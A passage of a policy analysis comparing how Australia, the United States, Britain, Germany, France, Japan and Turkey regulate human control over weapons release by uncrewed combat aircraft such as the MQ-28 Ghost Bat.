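It's less clear which sensor found the target first. Boeing credits the Super Hornet with identifying and tracking it but doesn't specify whether the fighter used radar or an infrared sensor. The E-7A could also have detected the target earlier with its large radar and directed the Super Hornet to it. Boeing's program director, Glen Ferguson, told Breaking Defense that the MQ-28 sent the missile its mid-course corrections, using an electronic warfare sensor that works much like a modern fighter radar. The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) had inferred that the MQ-28 served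 only as a launch platform and that the missile relied on the other aircraft's data.

Boeing's press release calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement". Under the American directive it would almost certainly count as semi-autonomous, because people chose the single target before the MQ-28 attacked it.

The last two commands combined two ways of authorizing a CCA to fire. "Commit" sent the aircraft after a designated target, and the clearance to fire separately authorized the weapon's release. An operator who had committed the aircraft could still refuse the shot if the target turned out to be friendly. Anduril's account of the first American shot includes a single order to engage. Boeing hasn't disclosed how long the MQ-28 waited between the final order and the launch, or whether the operator could have cancelled in that time.

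The Australians also split the work between two crews. The Super Hornet's crew was near the MQ-28, while the E-7A operator who authorized the shot was 100 to 200 miles (roughly 160 to 320 kilometers) behind it. This division can be a useful check, but only if the operator has independent evidence. If the operator simply accepted the Super Hornet's identification, the approval did not add a second assessment of the target. The trial could not test this properly because everyone involved knew that the target was a drone.

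The distance also makes the operator's link easier to jam. If an equally powerful jammer were 200 kilometers from the MQ-28 on the opposite side, the E-7A's signal from 160 kilometers would be only about 1.6 times as strong as the jammer's noise, compared with 100 times for a fighter 20 kilometers away. From 320 kilometers, the noise would be about 2.6 times as strong as the signal. As a radar plane, the E-7A has room for a more powerful transmitter. A Super Hornet could also relay the E-7A's orders if it stayed close to the MQ-28, though Ferguson said the fighter could be much farther away in real operations than it was in the test.

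One operator may also have to authorize shots for several aircraft. In June 2025, a single operator on an E-7A took control of two MQ-28s for a mission against an airborne target, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025). A third, virtual MQ-28 also took part, according to a Boeing executive quoted by TWZ. The December test involved a live missile but only one MQ-28, so nobody has yet shown publicly that an E-7A operator can judge several live shots at once.

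### The "system of control"

Australia has long resisted a ban on autonomous weapons. In *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, a statement to the UN talks before the 2019 session, the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva called a ban "premature" and asked for more discussion of how modern militaries exercise control. It added that uncontrolled or unpredictable weapons have no military use. Australia then described its own approach in a 2019 working paper on what it called a "system of control".

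The idea is that people control a weapon at many points in its life, not only when it is fired. Lauren Sanders, a former Australian Army legal officer now at the University of Queensland, gives the example of a soldier's rifle. The government decides to buy the rifle, testers confirm that it works as expected, lawyers check that its expected use is lawful, and the army trains the soldier and limits when they may shoot. In *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, Sanders (2024) counts nine stages in the Australian system, starting with the government's strategic priorities. Later stages include testing, legal review, rules of engagement and targeting directives. Evaluation after the attack feeds back into all the other stages.

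Sanders writes that, with good design and limits on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could carry out lethal strikes in full compliance with the law of war, with no human involvement after the decision to deploy it. This is close to Horowitz's reading of the American directive, except that the Australian system spreads human judgment over many people and several years instead of relying mainly on one commander.

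Sanders gives an example of how an early stage could restrict a later one. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can't judge this with a fixed formula, because the value of a target changes with the time, the place and the rest of the battle. The people who program or deploy the weapon could therefore block it from attacking wherever nobody can assess those factors properly. For an MQ-28, that might mean letting the aircraft select bombers over open ocean but requiring an operator's approval for every target near a civil air route.

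The main weakness is that each stage may rely too much on the others. If testing, legal review and the rules of engagement each missed one dangerous flaw in ten, and did so independently, only one flaw in 1,000 would get past all three. But if the lawyers and the officers who write the rules both rely on the same test results, a flaw missed in testing will probably get past everyone, and close to one flaw in ten could get through. Sanders warns that people may come to treat legal compliance as "someone else’s problem in the system", and that a military could adopt the approach superficially because it mostly describes what armed forces already do. She concludes that the approach is a useful framework, but that Australia still has to set the standards for each stage and decide which legal judgments a machine may make.

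### What the 2026 policy requires when an aircraft fires

In March 2026 the Australian Department of Defence addressed some of those gaps in its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which covers AI from research to retirement, in offices as well as in combat. At every stage an identifiable "Accountable Officer" must answer for what the AI does. When an aircraft moves from purchase into service, for example, a different officer takes over, and the department must document the transfer. The outgoing officer must also give the new one a record of the technology's risks and limits.

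The policy also repeats Australia's obligation under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions to review whether each new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Staff must seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" on whether AI in a weapon needs such a review, and at which stages. New mission software for the MQ-28 could therefore lead to another review, although the policy doesn't specify how large a change would require one.

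The policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The human's role depends on the "control model", the way people and the machine interact. Examples include a human in the loop, a human on the loop, and "Machine-Machine-Teaming", and the policy doesn't rank them. The Accountable Officer must ensure that the model suits the technology and that users have enough training for the risk involved. That officer could therefore choose a human on the loop for the MQ-28 and let it attack unless its operator stopped it.

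When a weapon is fired, the policy requires that the attack be lawful, that the people involved use "informed judgement and care", and that the aircraft stay within whatever controls its officers have chosen. Rules of engagement could be much stricter, but governments rarely publish them. The E-7A operator's clearance in the Woomera trial clearly meets the policy, but a future mission without such clearance might also meet it.

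Veñegas's *From hardware to algorithms* describes the Australian approach as a shift toward decision aids that support human judgment instead of replacing it. This description fits software that recommends targets better than it fits an aircraft that can launch missiles at them.

### Compared with the American rules

Neither country's general policy requires a human to approve every attack. In practice, they differ because the US Air Force has publicly promised that an operator will decide on every weapons release, and the Australian policy contains no equivalent. Boeing's Miller said after the bomb test that it kept "humans firmly in control", but a manufacturer can't make commitments for the Australian air force. If software selects the targets, the American directive also puts the weapon in a different category, and it may need senior review. The Australian policy makes no such distinction,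 and the same change would be a new choice of control model.

Someone close to the program makes that choice. The policy's examples of Accountable Officers include capability managers and sponsors, who may have good reason to want the aircraft in service on time. Under the American senior review, officials outside the program would make the decision on an autonomous CCA. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* cites that review as a contrast when it urges Australia to build points into its decision-support software where a human must review a recommendation before anyone acts on it.

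The American review matters less for the aircraft that either country is flying now, however, because a purely semi-autonomous CCA is exempt. Both countries would give such an aircraft a legal review, and in Australia one identifiable official would also have accepted its risks in writing. The US directive gives duties to many officials and commanders but doesn't single out one person in that way. But the directive covers autonomy of any kind, while the Australian policy covers only AI, which it defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. A simple program that attacked anything above a fixed speed might fall outside that definition, though Australia would still have to review the weapon under Article 36.

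Australia has disclosed more about its missile test than the United States has about its own. Boeing and Australian officials named the three aircraft, the type of target drone, the operator's location and the main commands, while the US Air Force hasn't disclosed where its operator was. But the United States has been more open about its rules. Its directive has published definitions, approval criteria and exemptions, so outsiders can work out how the rules would apply to a given order to a CCA. They can't do the same for the MQ-28, because the 11-page Australian policy mostly states principles.

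Both countries keep most results of their reviews from the public. The US Congress receives a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons. The Australian policy lists several outside bodies that oversee the department, including parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General, but it doesn't require a regular report on weapons that select their own targets. It also doesn't require the department to publish its legal reviews or name the Accountable Officer for a particular aircraft.

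### When the crew and the aircraft come from different countries

Australia and the United States agreed in 2024 to share CCA technology, and American forces have worked with the MQ-28. In June 2026 it flew from Rota, in the Northern Mariana Islands, in the US-led exercise Valiant Shield. Kadidal's *Ghost Bat conducts MUM-T flight with F-15EX* reports that a US Air Force F-15EX fighter flew with it near Guam. The US Experimental Operations Unit led the work with the drone, according to Tran's *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026*.

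The Air Current described the US military as operating the aircraft. Before the exercise, D'Urso (2026) wrote in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Take Part in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* that it was unclear whether fighter crews or people elsewhere would control the MQ-28. Tran mentions a ground control unit and "MQ-28 operators" but doesn't give the operators' nationality or the rules they followed.

The US extended its general assurance to the exercise. Pacific Air Forces' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* states that "a human remains in the loop for all critical decisions", but it doesn't specify which decisions are critical or which country's officer would make them. Neither government appears to have published a rule on who may authorize a shot when the crew and the aircraft come from different countries.

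If an Australian on an E-7A directed an American CCA, the US Air Force's promise would still hold as worded, because it reserves weapons release for "a human operator" without mentioning nationality. Australian law might be a harder problem, because Australia must review a weapon when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts it, and it's debatable whether borrowing an ally's aircraft for one mission counts as adopting it. The United States has never ratified the protocol that contains this duty. An American review might address many of the same questions, but the Australian officer would be relying on legal work done under another country's obligations.

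If an American pilot directed an MQ-28, American commanders would have to use it in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous, but the Pentagon may never have classified an aircraft that it doesn't own. The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot* notes that Australia and the United States also differ on how to designate responsibility for a system. If the MQ-28 shot down a friendly jet, Australia would look to an Accountable Officer who had no authority over the American pilot.

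The arrangement at Woomera suggests a way to handle this. An American fighter crew could identify the target while an Australian custodian on the E-7A decided whether to clear the MQ-28 to fire. Each would follow their own country's rules, and since the shot would need both of them, the stricter rules would apply. The two countries would still have to agree beforehand on what happens if the MQ-28 loses its link to the E-7A. If the American pilot could then take over as custodian, only the American rules would apply to the shot.

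## Rules on human control in British, European and Japanese programs

Britain, Germany, France and Japan all plan uncrewed jets to support their fighters, and Turkey has already fired missiles from one. The strictest rule for such aircraft would require a person to consent to each attack, as the US Air Force has promised. A looser rule would require a person to select the targets but let the aircraft decide when to fire. The loosest would require human involvement at some stage, which could mean a commander setting limits before takeoff. Australia's policy and the British, German and French rules are all of the loosest kind. Japan's rule appears stricter, but it governs research and development, not combat.

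### Britain

The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) commits £300 million over four years to a national CCA program and aims to have a demonstrator flying by "at least 2030". The Royal Air Force had hoped for faster progress. In its *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (2024), it wanted uncrewed aircraft that it could accept losing to be a critical part of its combat force by 2030. The production aircraft will be armed, and the government wants them to carry extra missiles, fly far ahead of crewed jets, and operate from aircraft carriers as well as land bases.

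The Royal Air Force says its first aircraft of this kind, StormShroud, blinds enemy radars to protect crewed jets. The British Army may have an armed wingman before the RAF does. In *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, the UK government promises up to 24 armed drones by 2030 to fly alongside Apache helicopters.

The 2024 strategy contains no rule on who decides to fire. It calls for aircraft that recognize targets automatically and carry out tasks "without continuous human control", including when disconnected. The foreword lists the debate on "ethical and legal employment" among the questions the air force still has to resolve.

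The rule comes instead from *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a UK Ministry of Defence policy for all British forces. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its "operational parameters" beforehand. The ministry argues that constant supervision could needlessly limit a weapon's performance, as when a ship must shoot at hypersonic missiles faster than a human could react. The United States made the same argument in Geneva about its Phalanx gun.

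A British commander could therefore send a CCA to attack any enemy bomber in a given area for 20 minutes, and the limits on area, time and target might count as the human involvement. Britain also says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. That pledge may still allow such a mission, because the UK Ministry of Defence calls a weapon unacceptable if it attacks without context-appropriate human involvement. If preset limits can provide that involvement, the pledge excludes very little. The air force's glossary also defines "fully autonomous" narrowly, reserving the term for systems that make decisions in all conditions without supervision. It calls a system "highly autonomous" if it makes its own decisions in conditions that an operator has specified.

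The campaign group Article 36 objected that the British phrase "could mean almost anything" and that the public was being told to leave the matter to the military. Richard Moyes, a founder of the group, sat on the ministry's AI ethics panel, but the ministry noted that the panel did not help make its policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

The ministry's later instructions address some of this criticism. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is mandatory for its staff and bases policy on "meaningful human control", exercised through human involvement suited to the context. For each situation in which the forces plan to use a system, someone must set out where that involvement occurs and who is accountable, and both must be reviewed if the situation changes. A British CCA program would therefore have to record whether the human involvement came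 from a pilot who marked each target or a planner who drew a box on a map, but it wouldn't have to publish that record.

Britain also reviews CCAs that the United States exempts from senior review because their pilots select every target. The UK Ministry of Defence requires an ethical risk rating for each use of AI, whoever selects the targets, and says AI in weapons merits "special attention". The most serious cases go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. However, the rating measures the risk that remains after safeguards, so a team with great confidence in its safeguards can keep the decision at a lower level. The ministry also describes its instructions as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that can't yet comply should plan how they will.

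These rules may soon change. The June 2026 investment plan promised new policy frameworks on dependable AI and its responsible use, and Britain has since changed government. *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says the new government has "doubled down" on military AI. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticizes the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, it would be hard to tell whether human involvement was preventing mistakes, particularly in attacks on ground targets.

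### Germany and France

Germany wants an armed aircraft but has not chosen one. According to Aviation Week, it is interested first in a fighter-bomber and wants to field an aircraft around 2029, perhaps mainly for experiments. It could eventually buy hundreds. *Rheinmetall and Boeing partner MQ-28 Ghost Bat for Germany* (Barton, 2026) links the purchase to the planned retirement of Germany's Tornado bombers around 2030.

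The likely bidders include Airbus, with the American-designed Valkyrie, and Boeing and Rheinmetall, with Australia's MQ-28. FlightGlobal reports that General Atomics and Anduril are promoting versions of both US CCAs. The main German design is the CA-1 Europa from Helsing, an AI company that plans to first fly it in 2027. Jennings reports in *Helsing reveals CA-1 Europa autonomous UCAV* that it will use Helsing's own Centaur software.

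German governments have opposed lethal autonomous weapons for years, but their stated positions wouldn't rule out most CCAs. The 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that were entirely beyond human control. In 2022, Germany, France and five other European countries proposed at the UN talks that states outlaw weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. A CCA that a commander sent to hunt bombers would be under a chain of command, so the proposed ban wouldn't cover it, though the regulations might, depending on what states agreed.

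In an example from Airbus (2026), a German pilot orders such an aircraft from the cockpit to take out the enemy's air defense, and it flies deep into enemy territory and destroys the position with a guided missile. The pilot has selected the target if he or she marked one known missile site, but the software selects it if the aircraft has to find whatever launchers are in the area.

Even after a mobile launcher's site has been marked, the crew can move the launcher before the aircraft arrives. If the aircraft then found a similar vehicle nearby, it would have to ask the pilot under a rule requiring consent to each attack, but a rule requiring only some human involvement could let it decide for itself whether to attack.

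France plans to fly an uncrewed combat aircraft with its Rafale fighters from 2033. Dassault, which makes both, has said the uncrewed aircraft will fly autonomously with a "man-in-the-loop". That suggests a person will approve attacks, but the phrase is the manufacturer's and doesn't specify which decisions the person makes.

The official French position is less specific. In a survey of other countries' policies, Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) writes that the French armed forces ministry stresses human judgment and opposes research and development of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The French ministry's ethics committee took a similar position in 2021, but it accepted letting a commander delegate tasks such as identifying and engaging targets to a weapon, within limits of time and space. France could therefore prohibit fully autonomous weapons and still let a wingman choose its targets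 among the aircraft in a defined area.

### Japan

Japan's rule is the strictest of the four, at least as newspapers have reported it. In June 2025 the defense ministry issued guidelines on AI in the research and development of military equipment. Defense Minister Nakatani said the country needed AI because of new ways of fighting and a rapidly declining population (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025).

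According to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'... Restrictions on Development of Uncontrollable Weapons*, Japan's defense ministry will not permit research or development of lethal weapons in which AI selects and engages targets without human intervention. Read literally, this rule prohibits weapons that the American directive would allow with senior officials' approval. Japanese projects go through a three-stage review of their risks, legality and technology.

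In the official English summary, which is softer, Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) lists "appropriate human involvement" among the requirements and wants projects to be consistent with the international talks on lethal autonomous weapons. A Japanese official who wanted more freedom could argue, as Britain does, that setting an area and a time is a form of human intervention. The Government of Japan wrote in a submission to the UN that the military should apply AI to support human decisions and that human involvement is essential. That is a reason to resist the argument, but it doesn't establish that a pilot must approve each shot.

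The guidelines will probably cover Japan's own uncrewed wingmen. The Japan Times expected them to apply to "unmanned combat-support drones". Japan is studying uncrewed jets to support the fighter it is developing with Britain and Italy but has not announced an armed model for production. The Japan Times also noted that the ministry's own officials carry out the screening, and that the screening's effectiveness depends on how much companies disclose about their AI.

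A guideline for research and development doesn't directly govern a pilot in combat. If Japan built an aircraft that could attack only marked targets, the design would still restrict the pilot. But if Japan bought a finished aircraft abroad, no Japanese project would have gone through the three stages, and the limits would have to come from purchasing rules or orders to the crews.

### Different words, similar aircraft

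Turkey's Kizilelma is further along than any of these aircraft. It launched two missiles in late 2025, but no reliable public account identifies who authorized the shots. Its maker, Baykar, said the aircraft's own radar tracked the target drone, but a person may still have chosen the target and given the order to fire.

| Country | Uncrewed aircraft | Weapons | Declared rule | What the rule requires |
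| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | National CCA, demonstrator by 2030 | Planned | Context-appropriate human involvement | Involvement at some stage |
| Germany | Not yet chosen, wanted around 2029 | Planned | No lethal weapons entirely beyond human control | Involvement at some stage |
| France | Wingman for the Rafale, 2033 | Planned | Human judgment, no fully autonomous lethal weapons | Involvement at some stage |
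| Japan | Combat-support drones, under study | None announced | No development of weapons that select and engage without human intervention | Probably human selection of targets |
| Turkey | Kizilelma | Has fired missiles | None found for its shots | Unknown |

None of these rules clearly requires consent to each attack. Britain lets people exercise "meaningful human control" through preset parameters, which comes close to how Horowitz reads the American directive, although the British phrase sounds stricter than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes the American, British and NATO wordings as three formulations on "one legal substrate".

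The first aircraft may well work in much the same way, however the rules are worded. A pilot would mark a target, and the aircraft would fly to it and attack, as in the Airbus example. The rules are more likely to produce different results later, when software can reliably find targets by itself and a government has to decide whether to allow that.

British and Japanese rules could conflict in the fighter program the two countries share, and the British government wants its CCA to use technology from that program. If the partners wrote shared mission software with a mode that let an aircraft attack any enemy fighter within preset limits, Britain might accept those limits as human involvement, while Japan's reviewers might refuse to let Japanese engineers work on the mode. The partners could then leave it out or let Britain add it separately.

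### What a buyer of an American CCA could change

The US Air Force has planned for foreign sales from the start. In 2025, General Jason Voorheis, who then ran its fighter purchases, spoke of "exportability by design" (Tirpak, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus*, 2025). The program keeps flight and mission software separate, so a buyer might be able to replace the mission software but would probably have to accept the flight software. Shephard Media's *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see progress across CCA efforts* reports that a common US government architecture already lets Shield AI and RTX integrate their products on the two American prototypes.

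In March 2026, Airbus was equipping two American-built Valkyrie jets in Germany with its own mission system, MARS (Airbus 2026). The Valkyrie is not one of the two US Air Force CCAs. MARS includes an AI program called MindShare, which replaces the pilot and can coordinate groups of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Grosswald interprets the arrangement as leaving the airframe design with Kratos, the American manufacturer, while giving Airbus authority over the mission software. If that is right, Germany could decide whether Airbus's code requires human consent to each attack.

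A buyer that kept the American mission software would also get its library of aircraft types, its threshold for labeling a track hostile, and its responses to a lost link. The US Air Force's promise would not apply to the buyer, because it concerns American operations. But if the Air Force enforced the promise by making the software wait for an operator's command before every weapons release, foreign pilots would face the same restriction unless they received a different version.

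British rules would require a written statement of ethical assurance for such software, and a senior officer responsible for AI must be satisfied that any foreign-made AI meets British policy. These requirements are hard to meet if the supplier won't reveal how the software identifies a target. The British instructions allow "alternative strategies" when secrecy or intellectual property prevents full access. For a CCA, testers could present the software with thousands of simulated airliners, friendly jets and enemy fighters and count its mistakes, without seeing the code.

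US export approval imposes separate limits. US law restricts the purposes for which a buyer may use American weapons and requires the US government's consent before the buyer transfers them to anyone else. A foreign company that wanted to modify the aircraft might also need a US license to receive the technical data. The Pentagon's directive requires sales of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to go through its existing checks on technology security and disclosure, but it does not make human consent to each shot a condition of sale. A buyer whose own rules allowed an autonomous mode might still need American permission or help to add one.

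Tightening human control should be much easier. A buyer could let only certain officers authorize attacks, make each authorization expire after 30 seconds, require a second sensor to confirm the target, or forbid shots near civil air routes. If the software had no setting for these rules, most of them could go into training and orders instead, but crews would have to follow them without the aircraft's help. The buyer would also do its own legal review.

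Each software update would test that independence. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, warns that advanced American defense technology comes with a loss of sovereignty, and argues that Britain can develop its own without giving up the alliance. By contrast, a Japanese defense ministry official quoted in Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) warns that working with the US military would be difficult if Japan's forces couldn't keep up with it. An ally that ran its own tests before installing each update could keep its own standard of human control, but its CCAs might spend months flying beside American ones with newer software.
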